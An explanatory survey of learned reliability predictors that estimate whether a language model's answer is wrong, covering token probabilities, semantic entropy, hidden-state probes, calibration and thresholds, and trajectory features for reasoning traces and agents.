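# Can a Learned Reliability Predictor Be Trusted to Flag a Language Model's Wrong Answers?

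## What a reliability predictor is and what trusting one would mean

A reliability predictor is a small statistical model that estimates how likely a language model's answer is to be wrong. It uses data from the process of generating the answer, such as the probabilities of the words the language model chose or the numbers inside its layers. Its output is a single number, the risk score, and a higher score always means a higher estimated chance that the answer is wrong. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) describe how a provider might use such a score to attach a warning to an answer that is probably false and hold back one that is probably unsafe.

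*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that models tuned to follow instructions often give high confidence scores to wrong answers. So researchers look for evidence that does not depend on the model's own statement, although asking the model how sure it is would be simpler.

### From a question to a flag

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the question "Who was the third president of the United States?", the network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates each token's list using the text up to that token. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state.

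The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the text. The program picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Suppose "James" gets 0.46 and "Thomas" 0.41, and the program picks "James". "Monroe" is then a likely continuation. That answer is wrong (the correct answer is Thomas Jefferson), but the program does not go back to change the first token.

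In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) had GPT-4 complete a sentence beginning "Pluto is the smallest", and it produced the false claim that Pluto is the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system. True completions exist but are awkward to reach from that opening. The paper describes two other ways a model can produce a false statement. Many correct phrasings may split the probability, so that a single wrong phrasing is more likely than any one of them, or random sampling may pick a wrong word. In any of these cases, the network could hold information that the statement is false and still produce it. Reliability predictors that use hidden states depend on that possibility.

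Token probabilities are the more obvious signal, and a low one somewhere in an answer hints that the answer may be wrong. The probability of a whole sentence is a weak hint, because it also falls when the sentence is longer or uses rarer words. In one of Azaria and Mitchell's examples, the model OPT-6.7b gave the false sentence "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of a longer, true sentence about water being essential.

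A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as its input while the language model itself stays fixed. To build one, a team puts questions with known answers to the language model, marks each reply right or wrong, and stores the hidden states next to the marks. *Grounding Probes* (2026) follows about as simple a recipe as there is. It averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at one layer into a single vector h, rescales that vector, and fits a logistic regression. Once the fitting is over, the whole calculation comes down to

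risk score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Fitting means choosing w and b so that wrong answers in the training set score near 1 and right ones near 0. Scoring a new answer then takes under half a millisecond, once the hidden states are available. In *Grounding Probes* they come from a second language model that processes the finished answer, but the arithmetic is the same for the hidden states of the model that wrote it.

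*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) sorts detectors by the access they need. Black-box methods use only the generated text, gray-box methods add token probabilities, and white-box methods use the model's internals, such as hidden states. A customer who uses a commercial model over the internet usually gets the text and, with some providers, the token probabilities, but not the hidden states.

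Suppose the predictor gives "James Monroe" a risk score of 0.81, and the system flags every answer that scores at or above a threshold the operator has chosen, say 0.5. What the system does with a flagged answer is a separate decision. Azaria and Mitchell proposed marking the statement as doubtful, or deleting it and generating another. The system could also pass the answer to a person, or the question to a stronger model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a probe estimates the smaller model's chance of success before that model has written anything, and the system uses the estimate to send a mathematics question to a model of either 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a router, which chooses a model in advance, saves the cost of running the small model on questions it sends elsewhere, whereas a cascade runs the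 small model on every question and escalates afterwards if needed. Sometimes no stronger model is available. *HARISSA* (2026) deals with models running on local hardware, where escalation can use up the time of every available model and still end in a wrong answer, so the system also needs the option of not answering.

### Ten answers, counted by hand

Here are ten invented answers with their risk scores. "James Monroe" is answer B.

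| Answer | Risk score | Outcome | Right answers with a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | wrong | 6 |
| B | 0.81 | wrong | 6 |
| C | 0.74 | right | |
| D | 0.66 | wrong | 5 |
| E | 0.52 | right | |
| F | 0.41 | right | |
| G | 0.33 | right | |
| H | 0.28 | wrong | 2 |
| I | 0.15 | right | |
| J | 0.08 | right | |

Four of the ten are wrong, so the base rate is 40%.

The usual measure of how well the scores separate wrong answers from right ones is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Four wrong answers and six right ones make 24 pairs. The last column counts the pairs in the correct order, for a total of 6 + 6 + 5 + 2 = 19, so the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

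With the threshold at 0.5, the system flags A to E, which are three wrong answers and two right ones. H is also wrong but isn't flagged, so it is a missed error. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches H but also flags F and G, which are right. The AUROC is 0.79 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

The scale of the scores does not affect the AUROC either. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. If the scores in the table were divided by 100, a threshold of 0.5 would flag no answers.

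This division destroys calibration. A calibrated predictor's scores match observed frequencies, meaning that 30% of the answers it scores at 0.30 are wrong. The ten scores above add up to 4.9, so the predictor forecast about five wrong answers, and there were four. Ten cases are too few to show much more than that. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome (here, a wrong answer) and 200 without for a precise calibration curve.

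### Where the idea came from

Declining to decide when the evidence is poor is an old idea in statistical classification. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did much to apply it to language models' own answers in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. This study from the AI company Anthropic examined models with up to 52 billion parameters and introduced two estimates.

For P(True), the researchers had the model answer a question, then showed it the question with its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigned to "(A)" was the estimate. Without worked examples in the prompt, the estimates were close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration. On short-answer tasks, first showing the model several of its own attempts at the question also helped.

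P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. The researchers drew 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were correct, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", which pushed the estimate towards two thirds. On trivia questions held out of training, the largest model's AUROC was 0.864. Training adjusted the whole language model along with the added output, so the predictor was not yet a probe in the strict sense. The researchers also raised the possibility that such a predictor may be learning how hard a question is in general, rather than what this particular model knows, and this doubt has persisted in the field.

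Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to label sentences as true or false from a language model's hidden states, without changing the language model itself. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, fed them to OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, and recorded 4,096-number hidden states from several of each model's 32 layers. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama, compared with 50% for guessing.

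Those sentences were all supplied answers, written in advance. The authors also tested the classifier on 245 statements that OPT had generated itself, with weaker results. At a threshold of 0.5, accuracy was between 56% and 64% depending on the layer, and the classifier called about 70% of the statements true when 48.6% were. It ranked the statements fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76, which is better than the accuracy would suggest. When the authors used 30% of the statements to choose a new threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to between 65% and 71%, so the 0.5 threshold was part of the problem.

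Later researchers extracted more information from hidden states. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists work that uses them to identify the type of an error. It also lists probes that estimate in one pass how much a model's answers would vary in meaning, which otherwise requires repeated sampling.

### Four things that trust could mean

Someone who says a reliability predictor can be trusted may mean any of four things, each of which needs a different test. The sections below discuss each one.

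The least demanding kind of trust is trusting the predictor to rank answers usefully. A team with time to check fifty of the day's thousand answers wants the fifty most likely to be wrong, so the scores can be on any scale. AUROC is a reasonable measure here, but there is no AUROC above which a model can be labelled useful, as Van Calster and colleagues state in the 2024 guidance.

Anyone who shows the score to users, or uses it to weigh the consequences of a decision, also needs it to be a correct probability. A score can rank cases well and still be far off as a probability. Two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, compared in the 2019 paper on calibration, had AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual threshold of 20% risk, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other, which had the slightly higher AUROC, would select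 206.

Good calibration on average can hide large errors. Fedorova and colleagues looked at computer-security answers from the model Qwen3-8B to which a predictor, already calibrated topic by topic, gave a 20% to 30% risk of being wrong. (They report confidence that an answer is right, which is subtracted from 100% here to give the risk.) The average predicted risk was about 24%, and about 25% of the answers were wrong. But where the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning, 50% were wrong, so the score would have badly misled a user who received one of those answers. Among the remaining answers, only 9.4% were wrong.

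Trust may also mean that the predictor can act as a gate, catching enough wrong answers, without too many false alarms, for people to rely on what it lets through. This depends on the threshold for flagging an answer, which can be badly placed even when the predictor ranks answers well. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found an extreme case in a language model's own verdicts. They asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises, and half of them did. The model answered YES every time. Yet the gap between its internal scores for YES and NO ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89. All the gaps lay on the YES side of the threshold, and moving the threshold by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

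The right threshold depends on the consequences of missed errors and false alarms. In the ovarian tumour example, a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one needed to treat a malignant tumour. If the scores are calibrated, an operator of a language model can weigh reviewers' time against the harm of a wrong answer in the same way. When wrong answers are rare, even a predictor that ranks answers well may raise mostly false alarms.

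The last meaning of trust, and probably the hardest to establish, is that the predictor keeps working when conditions change. Kadavath and colleagues tested their trivia-trained P(IK) predictor on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage, and its AUROC was 0.606, not far above guessing. When the training data included LAMBADA and other tasks, the AUROC was 0.853. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained predictor still ranked questions very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its probabilities were much less accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, was 0.194, against 0.042 for a predictor whose training had included arithmetic. A team that checked only the AUROC would have seen little wrong. Refitting can fix this problem, but it requires marked answers from the new setting.

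## Reading signals from a single answer

A predictor can score a single answer from the probabilities of its tokens, from the agreement among repeated answers to the same question, or from the model's hidden states. Token probabilities and agreement can serve as risk scores with little adjustment, because improbable or inconsistent answers are more often wrong. Hidden states can't be used as scores directly, so a team has to train a probe on answers it has already marked right or wrong.

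### Token probabilities and entropy

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. To offset its fall with length, the usual score averages logarithms over the answer's N tokens:

score = −(1/N) · Σ log P(token i | question, earlier tokens)

Many papers report perplexity, which is e raised to this score and ranks answers in the same order. In the earlier example, "James" had a probability of 0.46. If "Monroe" then had 0.97, the two terms are 0.78 and 0.03, so the score is 0.40. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99, the score would be 0.03.

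In "The third president of the United States was James Monroe", nearly every token is predictable, so averaging over the tokens dilutes the one doubtful choice. Using the largest single term instead avoids this, but one unusual word can then raise the score of a correct answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) remark in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that averaging has had some empirical success but has little theoretical justification.

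Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p · log p, summed over the vocabulary

If "John" had the remaining 0.13 probability in the example, the entropy at the first token would be about 0.99. It would be near 0 if one token had almost all the probability. Both scores take almost no extra computation because the network already computes the probabilities. Their main weakness is that they mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model that might begin its answer with "Thomas", "It" or "The" has high entropy at the first token even if every continuation names Jefferson.

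The same quantities can be computed from the layers inside the network. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) converted the hidden states at each layer into token probabilities and gave the resulting entropies and ranks to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. On trivia questions, it predicted whether Llama 2 13B was right with 77.9% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for always guessing the more common outcome and 59.9% for asking the model how confident it was. For the newer Llama 3 8B, however, asking the model did as well as the classifier (78.9% against 78.2%).

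### Agreement among repeated answers

Sampling the same question several times gets around the problem of wording, provided that the system compares meanings. Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy, has three steps. The language model generates ten answers with random sampling. A second model then groups them, putting two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The score is the entropy over the groups:

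semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) · log P(group)

The standard version computes each group's probability from the token probabilities of its answers. A "discrete" version uses the share of samples in each group instead, so it needs only the text of the answers, and it performs about as well. If six of ten answers say Jefferson, three Monroe and one Adams, the discrete score is 0.90. The score is 0 if all ten answers match and 2.30 if all ten differ.

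This score is the same for every answer to a question, so "Jefferson" and "Monroe" would both get 0.90. SelfCheckGPT, another sampling method, compares the samples with the answer being checked. In a simple version, the risk score is the share of samples that contradict that answer, which is 0.7 for "Monroe" and 0.4 for "Jefferson".

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of six models and five question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.687 for a logistic regression on the final hidden state. The comparison put the regression at some disadvantage, because it had only 400 training examples per question set and used only the last layer.

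Later results for semantic entropy are less impressive. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets under one protocol, with five samples per question. For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.625 on question answering, compared with 0.760 for plain perplexity. The smaller number of samples may be part of the reason. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) suggests another possible reason, which is that models tuned to follow instructions may give much the same answer every time even when they are uncertain, pushing the entropy towards zero. An error that the model repeats across samples gets a low score for the same reason.

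The grouping step can also fail. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes gave "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The grouping separated these answers, so the correct answer got a high score.

Sampling takes a lot of computation. According to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), such methods typically draw five or ten answers, and they must then compare the answers' meanings. Long texts require even more computation. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. The one-pass probes mentioned earlier, which *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) calls semantic entropy probes, avoid this extra computation. They are trained on entropy values,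 so nobody has to mark answers right or wrong.

### Fitting a probe to hidden states

The probe described earlier averaged the hidden states of an answer and scored the result. The same formula can score each token, using that token's hidden state instead of the average. In either case, the team has to choose a layer, a token position or a way of pooling tokens, and a regularization penalty for fitting the probe.

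The best layer to read from is usually past the early part of the network, but it differs between models. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, found the peak around layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and around layer 14 of 32 in Llama 2 7B. They suggest that the last layers discard information that doesn't help predict the next token. In Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, the last layer gave an average AUROC of 0.918, the middle layer 0.941 and the best layer 0.952, so the middle layer is a decent default.

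Cross-validation improves on this. For each layer, Lee and colleagues split the training answers into five parts, fitted a probe on four and scored the fifth, repeating until every part had been scored. Scoring all the layers took about 30 seconds for 5,000 examples. Averaging the probes from the best five layers, chosen without using test answers, gave 0.954, slightly above the best single layer.

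Token position can matter much more than this. At the first token of a claim, the hidden state cannot yet reflect the rest of the claim. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.55 at the first token, 0.77 at the second-last and 0.80 at the last. When Bhatnagar and colleagues compared ways of reducing a question to one vector, using the last token gave an AUROC 1.1 to 2.3 points higher (on a 100-point scale) than taking the average or maximum over tokens.

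The choice of layers and tokens also affects storage. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) stored the hidden states of all 32 layers at 96 token positions, which took about 25 megabytes per answer. The hidden state of one token at one layer takes about 8 kilobytes.

The last choice concerns the fit itself. A hidden state may have 4,000 numbers and the training set only a few thousand answers, so the fit can find weights that separate the training answers by accident. Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights. With y = 1 for a wrong answer, y = 0 for a right one and p for the risk score, the fit minimises

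Σ [−y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)] + λ · Σ w²

A larger λ forces the weights closer to zero. Han and colleagues penalised the absolute values of the weights instead, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The strength of the penalty is easy to neglect, but it can affect performance. When Lee and colleagues made it a thousand times stronger than a common default, the average AUROC of their best-layer probes on instruction-tuned models rose from 0.935 to 0.957.

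### Linear probes against more complex ones

Many papers propose more elaborate probes, such as ones that track how hidden states change from layer to layer. Lee and colleagues tested whether the added complexity helps. They compared a regularised logistic regression with twelve other designs, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of right and wrong answers. The regression had an AUROC of 0.952. Eleven of the alternatives scored between 0.680 and 0.890, and the twelfth applies only when moving a probe between datasets. A small neural network given the same hidden states as the regression came within 0.002 of it in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

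The paper's explanation is geometric. Subtracting the average hidden state of the right answers from that of the wrong answers gives a direction. Scoring answers by their position along this direction alone gave an AUROC of 0.834, and removing the direction from the data reduced detection to chance. A weighted sum can use this shift between the averages directly. Most of the remaining gap to 0.952 comes from correlations among the thousands of numbers in a hidden state, which a regularised linear fit can also take into account.

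The twelve alternatives were built for the paper, which doesn't present them as the strongest rivals, and several deliberately discard part of the hidden state. A published design, trained from its official code for the comparison, reached 0.928. More seriously, all the answers were supplied to the model rather than generated by it. In a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B, the direction found on supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers, which is no better than guessing. The figure of 0.952 is therefore little evidence of how well a probe would work in practice.

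Other studies support the conclusion about complexity, though. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that linear probes and small neural networks differed by at most 0.01 in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Han and colleagues found boosted decision trees only marginally better than logistic regression. Bhatnagar and colleagues gained 0.8 points by replacing a simpler network with a small transformer, the type of network that language models use.

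Salehmohamed and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Their transformer probes beat simpler networks on 15,000 answers from Llama 2 7B. But their simplest baseline averaged over all 32 layers and every token position, so it lost any information that choosing a good layer and position would have kept. It seems sensible to start with a well-regularised linear probe and adopt something larger only if it does better on new answers from the same model.

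### Three favourable results

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) give the most useful demonstration for long texts in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Marking a whole page right or wrong helps little when it mixes true and false statements, so they worked with entities such as names, dates and citations. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B described the US Supreme Court case Riley v. California and dated a shooting to April 13, 2010, but the shooting took place on August 2, 2009.

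The researchers labeled each entity by having Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark it as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. When the researchers planted errors in text from Wikipedia, the procedure caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Errors like these affect both the training and the test labels.

Each label covers a whole entity, but the error may lie in a single token, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002". Training therefore began by fitting every token's risk to the entity's label, then gradually shifted to fitting only the highest risk within each entity. This lets one high-scoring token flag a false entity, while still requiring every token in a true entity to score low.

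The researchers trained linear probes and LoRA probes, which add small trainable matrices to the language model's own layers. They tested both on LongFact (long factual answers), HealthBench (long medical answers), TriviaQA (short trivia questions) and MATH (mathematics problems). The table shows AUROCs, and its third column gives the highest among perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy.

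| Test | Language model | Best uncertainty score | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
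| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

Probes have a large advantage on long text. On short questions and mathematics, the advantage depends on the model, and for the 8B model the linear probe did slightly worse than the best uncertainty score. The mathematics result is still surprising because the training data had no labels for mathematical errors.

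The matrices that a LoRA probe adds change what the language model writes, an effect the AUROC doesn't measure. With the default settings, the 8B model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%, and a judge model rated its replies better than the original model's only 34.4% of the time. A penalty for departing from the original model's outputs removed this damage and kept the AUROC at 0.890. The authors still consider the method too unreliable for production. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the true entities in LongFact, the LoRA probe on the 70B model caught 72% of the false ones.

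Han and colleagues used probes to score whole claims. GPT-4o-mini split each long answer into self-contained statements, a language model processed each one, and a probe scored the hidden state at the statement's last token. The hidden states therefore come from a second pass over rewritten claims after the answer is finished. The researchers trained the probes on claims about general topics and tested them on biographies. The probes' AUROC rose only from 0.726 for a 3-billion-parameter model to 0.758 for a 405-billion-parameter model.

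The probes are attractive because they roughly matched the best sampling methods with far less computation. They used up to 100 times less than a method that compares the claims in ten extra answers, and a little more than ten times less than methods that use five samples.

*DRIFT* shows that a score can be available before the model writes anything. Bhatnagar and colleagues had models answer questions from four collections, used GPT-4o to mark the answers, and trained small networks on hidden states from an intermediate layer. One version used only the question's tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.873, compared with 0.785 for semantic entropy. Adding the answer's tokens raised it to 0.940. Across three models and four collections, the question-only version beat semantic entropy in 11 of 12 cases, and including the answer added between 1 and 7 points. The researchers estimate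 that the detector needs less than 0.1% of the computation for generating one token. They built it to detect missing knowledge and say that it can't detect errors that come from false training data or faulty reasoning.

### Choosing a signal

| Signal | Access needed | Extra work per answer | When the score is ready | Marked answers for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none | As each token appears | None |
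| Repeated samples | Text is enough | Usually 5 to 10 more answers, plus comparisons | After the last sample | None |
| Probe on the answer | Hidden states | A few milliseconds or less | During or just after the answer | Hundreds to thousands |
| Probe on the question | Hidden states | A few milliseconds or less | Before the answer | Usually thousands |

All four need some marked answers to set a threshold and test the result. Using hidden states does not guarantee a better score. In tests by Li and colleagues on Llama 3.2 3B, methods based on token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.665, compared with 0.659 for methods based on the model's internals. The internal methods varied widely: one scored 0.567 and another 0.755.

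If answers are short and the provider exposes token probabilities, those are the obvious place to start. Sampling suits a customer who gets only text, or a team that has no marked answers for a new subject, as long as each answer is valuable enough to justify the cost. Running the samples in parallel shortens the delay but doesn't reduce that cost.

A probe on the answer makes sense for an operator who runs the model's weights and handles many similar questions. It adds negligible delay. Salehmohamed and colleagues measured at most 7 milliseconds for a probe, compared with about 4.3 seconds to generate an answer. Labeling is the main expense. Lee and colleagues found that full logistic regression needed around 500 examples to overtake a simpler method that compresses the hidden states first. Han and colleagues used between 1,500 and 4,500 claims per model, and automatic checking by web search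 cost about $6.60 per thousand. Long answers need long training examples. When Obeso and colleagues trained probes only on short answers, the probes stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones.

Scoring the question alone is useful when the system can still handle it differently, such as by sending it to a stronger model. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) found this most reliable for short, constrained answers. For open-ended questions, training on the share of wrong answers among several attempts worked better than training on a single right-or-wrong label. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) describes early warning as the main benefit of probes, since the model's output confidence detected errors better than probes did in every tested model above 410 million parameters.

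Someone who uses a closed model can also probe an open model that reads the finished text, as *Grounding Probes* does. Han and colleagues did this with claims by GPT-4o-mini and got AUROCs from 0.625 with a 3-billion-parameter open model to 0.708 with a 405-billion-parameter one. Obeso and colleagues found that AUROC fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when their LoRA probes scored text from other models. The method requires running a second model, and the score depends on what that model has learned about the subject. All of Obeso and colleagues' probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because a small model has not learned enough to identify some true statements.

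## Reading signals from a reasoning trace or an agent's run

Many language models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Some also work as agents. The model writes an action, such as a shell command or a database query, a program runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next action. A trajectory is the sequence of steps in either process, together with the signals from each step. It usually has only one label, for whether the final result was right.

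A probe on a short answer can use a single hidden state or an average, but an average over hundreds of steps hides the few that matter. Trajectories also vary in length, while a logistic regression needs a fixed number of inputs. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, point out further difficulties with agents. A tool can fail or return bad data, and one poor early choice can spoil every later step while the agent remains confident. Labeled examples are also scarce because each requires a complete run.

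*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined solutions to competition mathematics problems by a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A stronger model marked each segment as valid or invalid, with some human checking. More than 85% of the switches from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the solution. The text that followed was usually coherent but built on the mistake, and wrong solutions were much longer than right ones. Length alone is therefore a signal of error, and a more elaborate score has to predict errors better than length does.

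### From steps to features

After the number of steps, the simplest features are statistics that summarize how a quantity varies over a reasoning trace. In *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding*, Trivedi, Surineni and colleagues (2026) tracked twelve such quantities, including token entropy and the gap between the two most probable tokens. They computed seven statistics for each, such as its mean, maximum, spread and slope. With the length of the trace included, every trace has 85 features.

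The summaries predict failure far better than a single point on the curves. For the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems, the entropy of a single token predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. A logistic regression on all 85 features reached 0.86.

Other features measure how far the hidden state moves between steps. If h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states at the ends of two successive steps, two common measures are

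change of direction = 1 − (h₁·h₂) / (|h₁| |h₂|)

relative size of the move = |h₂ − h₁| / |h₁|

Path efficiency, a related measure, is the straight-line distance from the first state to the last divided by the total distance travelled. A path that goes 3 units east and then 4 units north has an efficiency of 5/7, or about 0.71. Doubling back lowers the efficiency.

For agents, a predictor can also read the hidden state at the last token of each action, after the model has generated a command but before the command runs.

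### Reasoning traces

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) used displacement to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would solve GSM8K problems. Their prompt made the model begin each step with the word "Step" and put a marker before the final answer. They saved the hidden state just before each "Step" and just before the marker.

Between the first two steps, the hidden state moved almost the same average distance in right solutions (170.1) as in wrong ones (169.8). Between the last step and the answer marker, it moved farther in right solutions (115.0 versus 101.6). A logistic regression that combined the state before the answer marker with the last move between steps had an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.765 for token-probability features at the step boundaries and 0.649 for the number of steps alone. When the researchers resampled the solutions to balance their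 lengths, the AUROC was still 0.847, so length doesn't explain the result.

It is less clear how much the movement itself contributes. Averaged over layers, a predictor using only the state before the answer marker had an AUROC of 0.81, and adding the last move raised it only to 0.83. The model has finished reasoning by the time it reaches the answer marker, although the paper describes the method as prediction in mid-reasoning. Features from the first two or three steps gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.63.

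The predictor also depended on the format of the model's steps. The predictor trained on the fixed format had an AUROC of 0.60 when the model solved GSM8K problems without instructions on how to lay out its steps. All the tests used versions of one model.

For each reasoning step, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, computed how similar the tokens were to one another at each layer, then added up how much this pattern changed from layer to layer. In three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, wrong solutions tended to show less change in certain late steps. Predictors that used this measure matched or beat token-probability scores on most of the six benchmarks, but they also used the token count, so the comparison doesn't show how much this measure contributed.

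*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) uses only generated text. After each step of a solution, Zhao had the model complete the solution five times from that point and computed the entropy of the five final answers. A 2-1-1-1 split among the answers gives an entropy of 1.33, a 3-1-1 split 0.95, a 4-1 split 0.50, and full agreement 0.

Consider two invented solutions with these entropies after successive steps:

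- 1.33, 0.95, 0.50, 0
- 1.33, 0.50, 0.95, 0

The total drop is the same, but the second solution has a rise in the middle. Zhao's hypothesis was that such rises indicate trouble.

The main experiment used one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 300 GSM8K problems. Of the 221 solutions in which the entropy never rose, 68.8% were right, compared with 46.8% of the 79 in which it rose at least once. The size of the total drop had almost no correlation with correctness, but accuracy was lower when there were more rises, falling from 50.8% with one rise to 28.6% with two or more.

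A rise is a weak flag for wrong answers. The model got 111 of the 300 problems wrong, and 42 of those solutions had a rise, so recall was 38%. Precision was 53%, compared with a base rate of 37%.

In the paper's wider tests, solutions without a rise were again more accurate than solutions with one, by 11.5 percentage points on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, 33.3 points on 500 harder problems (MATH-500), and 34.7 points for another model, Mistral-7B, on 300 GSM8K problems. So the direction of the effect seems fairly robust, but its size doesn't. Three repeat runs with different random seeds gave gaps of 5.2 to 13.8 points, well below the original 21.9. Overall accuracy was 63% in the main experiment and about 90% on the full test set, so something besides the number of problems must have changed.

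Two simpler methods did about as well as the entropy method or slightly better. Zhao also sampled three complete solutions per problem, took the majority answer and kept the 73.7% of problems with the most agreement. Accuracy on these was 70.6%, compared with 68.8% for the entropy method at the same coverage, and the three solutions used about 830 tokens per problem instead of roughly 1,500. Ranking solutions by length alone, shortest first, did about as well as the entropy method averaged over all levels of coverage.

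### Agents' runs

Zhang and colleagues' method for agents, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, uses only token probabilities. It computes 48 features in four groups:

- how confidence changes from step to step
- how much it varies within a step
- its level in the first and last steps
- the number and length of the steps

A logistic regression turns these into a probability of success. The researchers tested it on eight benchmarks, mostly with agents that write Python code to use tools. A judge model marked the results and agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of the cases they checked.

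The 48-feature predictor had an AUROC of 0.752 on SimpleQA (short factual questions), 0.706 on GPQA (graduate-level science) and 0.644 on Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many disciplines). Simpler scores, based on the agent's stated confidence or average token probability, reached at most 0.699, 0.649 and 0.628 on the same benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three, the 48 features improved AUROC by only 0.016 over the best simpler score.

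The first and last steps most often provided the strongest single feature. When only 100 to 400 runs from SimpleQA were available for training, the simple regression was more accurate and more stable than neural networks that read the whole sequence of token probabilities.

The researchers then trained one predictor on seven benchmarks and applied it to the eighth, GAIA, which tests planning and tool use. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a predictor trained on GAIA itself. But the general predictor ranked the runs less well, with an AUROC of 0.647 against 0.686.

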